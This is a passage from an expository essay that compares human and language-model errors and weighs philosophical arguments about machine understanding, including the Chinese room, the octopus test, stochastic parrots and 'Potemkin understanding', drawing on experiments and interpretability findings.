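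The researchers looked for remaining differences in the 56 tasks on which people and all four model settings had made errors that the method could reproduce. They compared errors within the same task so that a classifier could not tell human errors from model errors merely by recognising which tasks are hard for models. For each error, the classifier was given only how often the edited program used each of the 160 functions, compared with the reference program.

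A classifier's score is the probability that it rates a machine error as more machine-like than a human error on the same task. Guessing would score 0.5. Three kinds of classifier scored 0.65 to 0.69 on the combined errors from all model settings. The table gives the results for each setting, with a single range covering both of the last two rows.

| | Tasks solved | Extra shortening of error programs | Errors from choosing the wrong property | Classifier score against people |
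|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% | 0.68–0.77 |

People solved an average of 59.9% of the tasks on a single attempt. Errors from the two machine settings that did worse than people were easier to tell from human errors. For the two stronger settings, the scores for telling machine and human errors apart were not reliably above chance. No single clue distinguished machine errors from human ones. The machines' error programs contained extra arithmetic in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people, who more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

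The evidence that models make more human-like mistakes as they improve is weak. Qwen made only 112 distinct errors on the 56 tasks and GPT-OSS at high effort made 128, compared with more than 200 for each of the weaker settings, so real differences may have gone unnoticed. Across all the tasks, people chose the wrong property in 45% of their reproduced errors, which is closer to the rates for the weaker settings. Requiring everyone to have failed also excludes the tasks that only people or only models get wrong, where the differences are probably largest.

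The comparison is also flawed because the programs for the human and machine errors were proposed by different models. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro for the human errors, but it was no longer available for the machine errors, so they used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The classifier could have learned to tell the two models' editing styles apart. This should have affected all four settings in much the same way, so it doesn't easily explain why the weaker ones were easier to identify, but it could account for much of the small signal that remained for the stronger ones. This matters for the Potemkin argument, covered in the next section, which depends on whether machines misunderstand things in the ways people do.

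### How old is the captain?

Some errors that seem peculiar to machines are also well known in humans. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children calculated an age from the two numbers, using the same shortcut as the models that subtracted five small kiwis.

Adults can also answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked, much as models do on altered puzzles. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most said two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's.

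The content of an argument can also distort people's judgement of its logic. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models showed the same bias.

Irrelevant content misleads people in these examples too, so anyone who argues that a system can't reason merely because such content misleads it would have to say the same of people. The examples don't show that people and models are equally prone to these errors. People did far better than the models on the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, for instance.

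Even adversarial images affect people to some extent. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google altered photographs to fool several networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong one of two categories. The same alterations had less effect when turned upside down, so they weren't just making the pictures harder to see.

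The alterations in that experiment were noticeable, and people have little trouble with such pictures when given unlimited time. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues used much fainter alterations and set no time limit. When asked which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat, for example, people chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. Human vision seems to respond to some of the patterns that fool networks, but the effect is much weaker in people, whose guesses barely shift under alterations that can make a network confidently wrong.

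### Performance and competence

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines often confuse performance with competence. In this distinction, which he took from linguistics, competence is what a system knows or can compute, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, someone who mistakenly says that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark can still know the story of Noah. To make comparisons fairer, Firestone proposed giving machines some human limitations, giving people some of the machines' limitations, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

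Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had tried the second of these in 2019. Networks sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object. This looks absurd to people, who can say that the picture shows nothing, but the network has to choose one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen, and people guessed correctly more often than chance. Marin Dujmović and colleagues replied in 2020 that the agreement was weak and depended heavily on which alternative labels people could choose from.

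The distinction between performance and competence can become an excuse, because one can blame almost any failure on the test conditions. To support the claim that a model has an ability it failed to show, someone has to remove the suspected obstacle and test the model again. In the box-searching game, GPT-5 played almost perfectly once text accompanied the images. Successes need a similar check, because a model can perform well without competence, for example by relying on a ruler beside a mole.

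People and models often receive different amounts of instruction, which makes their errors hard to compare. One study tested how well each handled sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training with feedback, while the models got no examples. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2022 with a short prompt containing a few examples, the larger models did as well as the people or better.

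Time limits can favour either people or machines. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, to make the viewing conditions more like a network's single pass, and they note that people might have done better with more time. The same limit would be hard to justify in a comparison with a reasoning model that can write thousands of tokens before it answers.

Access to notes and other tools also affects the comparison. In the box-searching game, the models could always see a complete list of their earlier moves. Human participants in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues averaged 0.900 when they had to remember their moves and 0.981 when they could see them. In a card-sorting test with hidden rules, the same aid raised their average from 0.782 to 0.838. Comparing a model's score with the lower human averages would make the model look better at searching or sorting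 when it might only have had better notes.

The choice of questions alone can produce a gap between human and model scores. Suppose people and a model each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher builds a test from the 100 questions the model got wrong, people will get about 90 of them right, and the model will get none right if it repeats its answers. A test built from the questions people got wrong would reverse the scores. Real tests are rarely this lopsided, but the selection rules of Humanity's First Exam and CORE-100 favoured people.

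## Arguments over whether these systems understand

People would still disagree about whether these systems understand anything even after a fair comparison of errors, partly because they use the word "understand" for different things. Some mean competent use of language, such as answering questions as a fluent speaker would. Others mean that a system's words connect to the world, so that its word "bear" refers to bears. Others require a model of the situation that supports new inferences, such as whether climbing a tree would help someone escape a bear. And some reserve the word for the conscious experience of a sentence making sense.

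An argument that works for one meaning of "understand" may fail for another, because a person or program can meet one meaning without meeting another. A tourist with a phrase book can ask for the station competently without knowing which of the words means "station". A chess program has a usable model of the board, though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer "no" when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

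Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back for the ones he receives, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. People outside send him stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

1. A person can carry out any program by following its rules.
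2. Searle could carry out a program that answers questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer running that program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. Therefore, running a program is never enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of Searle, the rule book and his notes does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols meant "hamburger". He also found it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could jointly understand what the person did not. A letter in The New York Review of Books cited that remark as proof that he had "frankly misunderstood the systems reply".

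Searle's argument still fails if the man memorises the rules. *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, points out that the man would be running one program by means of another, as computers routinely do. A laptop can simulate an older computer, which may be able to open a file that the laptop's own software can't read. The two machines have different abilities, even though the simulated one is entirely inside the laptop. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't establish that nothing running inside him understands it.

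The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by David Cole that reverses Searle's intuition. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. Their joint activity produces someone who understands English, although none of the neurons understands it and they would find that result implausible.

This exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the system understands. Searle fairly objected that the only evidence of the system's understanding was its good answers, when the dispute was over whether good answers are enough. His intuition is also less reliable for large programs. GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce a token, so at one multiplication a second, Searle would spend more than 5,000 years on the first token. This doesn't refute his argument, which concerns what is possible in principle,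 but it is hard to be confident about whether such a process could amount to understanding by picturing a man with a rule book.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. Their fluency alone can't undermine it, because Searle assumed from the start that the program's answers were perfect. For the same reason, errors such as miscounting letters or misreading clocks can't support it. Searle later described his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and the encyclopedia notes that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change. If "understand" means conscious grasp, though, nobody has a test that would show he is wrong.

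### An octopus on the line

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument about training data instead of programs. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the two people. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

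1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an utterance and something outside language that the speaker wants to communicate.
2. Training on text alone provides only form.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal the relation.
4. Therefore, training on text alone can't teach a system meaning.

One reply to the third premise is that text contains a lot of structure. Someone given only a table of the distances between French cities could draw an accurate map, except that they wouldn't know which way to turn it or whether it was a mirror image. The positions of three cities that don't lie in a line would settle both questions. Text may work similarly. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions corresponding to latitude and longitude inside Llama 2. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick had reported that after a few examples linking direction or colour words to a simple artificial world, the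 largest version of GPT-3 could apply other such words to it. The model already had most of the structure, and the examples connected it to that world.

Some philosophers would reject the first premise too, since they hold that a word's meaning consists largely of its connections to other words. Nobody understands "bachelor" without connecting it to "unmarried", and there is no object to point to for "justice". On this view, text contains much of what there is to learn about meaning.

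The second premise no longer describes most leading systems. A vision-language model learns from pictures as well as words, and reinforcement learning on programs gives a model information about what happened when its code ran. Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to training on form and allowed that other data could help. So even if their argument is sound, it applies to few systems in use in 2026.

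Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, whose advice was useless. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice, but this proves little about whether they understand, because they were trained on internet text that contains a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had read nothing about either.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this criticism its most famous label, "stochastic parrot", in a 2021 paper mostly about the costs and biases of large models. They wrote that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning.

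Part of this is a claim about how the models work. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the mechanism it describes to an n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows the few words before it. Counting alone is of limited use because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, and no amount of text could include more than a tiny fraction of them.

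Transformers can make predictions that can't come from counting word sequences in their training data. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" comes up again later, a mechanism called an induction head helps the model continue with "Jordan". An early attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a later head finds the token with that mark and copies it into the prediction. The same mechanism completes repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have seen in training. The clock network's use of trigonometry and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board are also more than counting.

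But models also memorise some passages word for word and learn simple statistics of neighbouring words, so "parrot" accurately describes only part of what they do. *Against LLM Reductionism* lists related charges, such as that models only match patterns or retrieve answers from a massive look-up table. The look-up table claim is testable, and it is false of the mechanisms just mentioned. "Pattern matching" is so vague that it is hard to say what would refute it.

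The other part of the criticism, that models have no access to meaning, repeats the octopus argument. Finding an induction head doesn't settle it, because copying a name doesn't require knowing who the person is.

### What a good predictor needs to know

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same training objective. He used the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit, and argued that a model has to work out who did it to predict the next word. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has similarly argued that a system can't predict the next word really well without understanding what came before.

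1. Training pushes a model to predict text as accurately as possible.
2. What people write depends on the situation they are writing about, so accurate enough prediction requires a model of that situation.
3. Large language models predict text very accurately.
4. Therefore, they have learned models of the situations that text describes.

"Accurate enough" and "very accurately" may not be the same level of accuracy, because partial models and tricks also lower the loss, often by more than understanding does. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has five equally likely suspects. Solving the mystery lowers the loss on one token by ln 5, or about 1.61. If commas make up 5% of the tokens, lowering the loss on each comma by 0.01 reduces the total loss by 50, about 30 times as much.

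A defender can reply that a model eventually runs out of easy improvements, and then solving mysteries is one of the few ways left to lower the loss. That seems right, and it makes the argument a good explanation of why models learn as much about the world as they do. But it also implies that whatever affects few tokens is the last thing they will learn, if they learn it at all. The taxi models' poor maps show how well a network can predict before it runs out of easy improvements. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, and Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules take less computation at that stage.

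In 2023, Sutskever said that a network trained on prediction was "learning a world model". By late 2025, as The Yale Review reports, he was also saying that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Both statements can be true if the networks learn real but patchy world models.

### Unhumanlike errors and language alone

Melanie Mitchell argues that people who understand a problem can usually still solve it when someone rewords it, whereas language models sometimes can't. She concludes in The Yale Review that whatever world models such systems may have "are not like ours". This claim is weaker than saying they understand nothing, and it is easier to defend.

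She had set a stricter standard in Science News' 2024 article *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, calling "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation" the core of understanding. She and Martha Lewis had tested this with letter puzzles, such as what ijkl changes to if abcd changes to abce. Both people and GPT models answered ijkm. The researchers then rearranged the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u, so that qrst should change to qrsb instead of qrsu. People still did well, but the GPT models got worse.

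Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code. Their reply relies on the distinction between performance and competence, and this time the model was retested with the suspected obstacle removed. The models Lewis and Mitchell tested are also several generations old. The best models now make few mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, which weakens the argument from frequent, baffling errors.

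People are inconsistent too, so inconsistency alone does not show that a system is unhumanlike. The work on error consistency supports calling these systems unhumanlike on images, but the evidence on written puzzles is more mixed.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that training on language alone will never come close to producing human intelligence, even if it continues until "the heat death of the universe". They reasoned that much of what people know isn't verbal, so text records only a small part of it. Mitchell adds that children form concepts first and learn the words for them later, while a language model starts with the words. People also intervene in the world and care about what happens to them.

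Learning in a different way can still produce much the same knowledge, however. People who have been blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from conversation, including which colours others consider similar. They have other senses and a body, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it shows that talk can convey more about experience than one might expect. Since few leading systems now learn from language alone, anyone making the argument would have to explain what images and feedback still leave out. ActiveVision gives LeCun and Browning some indirect support, because models trained on huge numbers of pictures did extremely badly at looking around in one. Perhaps the ability to act and see the result is what matters, rather than pictures as such.

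### Potemkin understanding

According to Russian legend, Grigory Potemkin put up fake villages to impress Catherine the Great. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use his name for a machine that passes a test of understanding without understanding the material. They first ask why a short exam tells us anything about what a person understands.

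Take the concept of a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. An interpretation f of the concept labels every possible example as right or wrong, and f* is the correct interpretation. People could in theory misunderstand haikus in endless ways, but in practice they misunderstand them in only a few. Call the set of interpretations that people actually have F_h. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

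if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, nobody with a human misunderstanding can answer all of the keystone questions correctly.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others accept any three short lines. A single poem with a 5-8-5 pattern is then a keystone, because both groups would wrongly accept it. Now suppose a machine accepts any poem that mentions a season. If the 5-8-5 poem doesn't mention one, the machine correctly rejects it and passes the test, even though it would call a limerick about autumn a haiku.

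Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a human exam is valid for language models if the set of possible machine interpretations, F_l, is the same as the set of possible human interpretations, F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the exam would still be valid if models misunderstood in ways humans don't, as long as no model with such a misunderstanding could pass. For most exams, nobody has checked whether such a model could pass.

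"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as its first test of understanding, on the theory that a person who can define a haiku can also recognise one. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept they had defined correctly, generate an example under given constraints, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that broke it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

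The table shows how often models failed to apply concepts they had correctly defined. The researchers doubled the error rate for classification, so that 1 means no better than guessing. The second column gives the original error rate, before doubling.

| | Classifying (as published) | Classifying (actual errors) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
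| GPT-4o | 0.53 | about 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse than they are. The post overcorrects by halving all three columns, though the researchers had doubled only the first. More importantly, it objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study didn't measure how often people fail these tasks. The writer still guesses that people would do better than the models, which is plausible.

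Without that measurement, the study can't establish its boldest claim, that the models combine right and wrong answers in ways no human would. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but these can't replace a comparison group. Some of the errors may also be reasonable disagreements. For example, the psychology questions required the models to match experts' judgements about 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

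The researchers anticipated the complaint that giving one correct definition is too easy a test of understanding. They simulated stricter exams that also required correct classifications, and this improved the results only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. Even a model that is right 90% of the time would pass that test only 35% of the time.

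A further experiment tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its output was an example. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o was inconsistent 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. The average across nine models was 11%.

In an automatic test, the researchers had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. About 31% of the grades were wrong by the test's standard. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't count cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it. But a mistaken grade doesn't always mean the model misunderstood a concept. In their example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then failed to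 agree with its own answer. A person who knows what a third cousin is could make the same mistake by losing count of the generations.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Beger and colleagues used a similar logic to test newer models on grid puzzles, and their results support the same conclusion. LeGris and colleagues, with their error programs, come closest to answering the separate question of whether F_l resembles F_h. They found the stronger models' errors hard to tell from people's, which is mildly encouraging for the use of human exams to test models, but the comparison covered only one kind of puzzle.

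### Connections inside the network

Beckmann and Queloz look inside the models instead. They start from a long philosophical tradition in which understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the network has connected.

Understanding a concept involves connecting the different forms in which the same thing can appear. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge and described its beautiful orange colour. The feature therefore affected the model's output and was not merely correlated with the bridge.

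State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also includes tracking facts that change, as Othello-GPT did with its board. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The main example is the clock network, which replaced a table of memorised sums with one method that covered them all.

One could object that this makes understanding too easy to attain. A pocket calculator also follows a general rule for addition, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the calculator's designers unified the cases under a rule, while the network found its method by itself. That difference is real, but it concerns how the system acquired the rule, and it is not obvious why this history should affect what the system understands now.

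Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge the limits of their account. A model usually applies several mechanisms to a problem at once, some good and some bad, and the best one doesn't reliably determine the answer. For example, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logic of a syllogism correctly but is overridden by others that respond to whether the content is believable. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", and conclude that we can't tell, even from broad success, whether a model used a sound principle or many shortcuts.

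There is some systematic evidence that these systems combine memorization with more general mechanisms. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed verbatim recitation and factual recall but largely preserved logical reasoning, which suggests that the two kinds of mechanism are separable to some degree.

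Beckmann and Queloz contrast models with people, who they say can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. People can do this, but those who calculated the captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats did not. Beckmann and Queloz also say that language models have a hard time discovering new principles after training, but ARC scores have risen so much since they wrote this that the claim is already dated.

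### What evidence could settle

Experiments could in principle settle whether a system predicts text with a general model or with tricks, whether its errors resemble people's, and whether it correctly uses the concepts it can correctly define. Some of these disagreements have already narrowed.

People could still disagree about whether a system "understands" if its competence is reliable but unlike a human's, or about whether meaning requires contact with the things words refer to. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, contrasts the change in word use with the change in opinion. People may come to say that a chatbot understands them, as they say that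 an automatic door knows when to open, without changing their minds about machines.

Searle's dispute is hard to classify as either verbal or empirical. If there is a fact about whether a program has conscious experience, that fact doesn't depend on how people use a word, but no one has proposed an experiment that would convince both sides.

Disagreements over what "understand" means still have practical effects, because people draw conclusions from the word. Someone who hears that a model understands a contract will expect it to correctly answer questions about clauses that nobody has asked about yet. That expectation is easy enough to test without agreeing on a definition.
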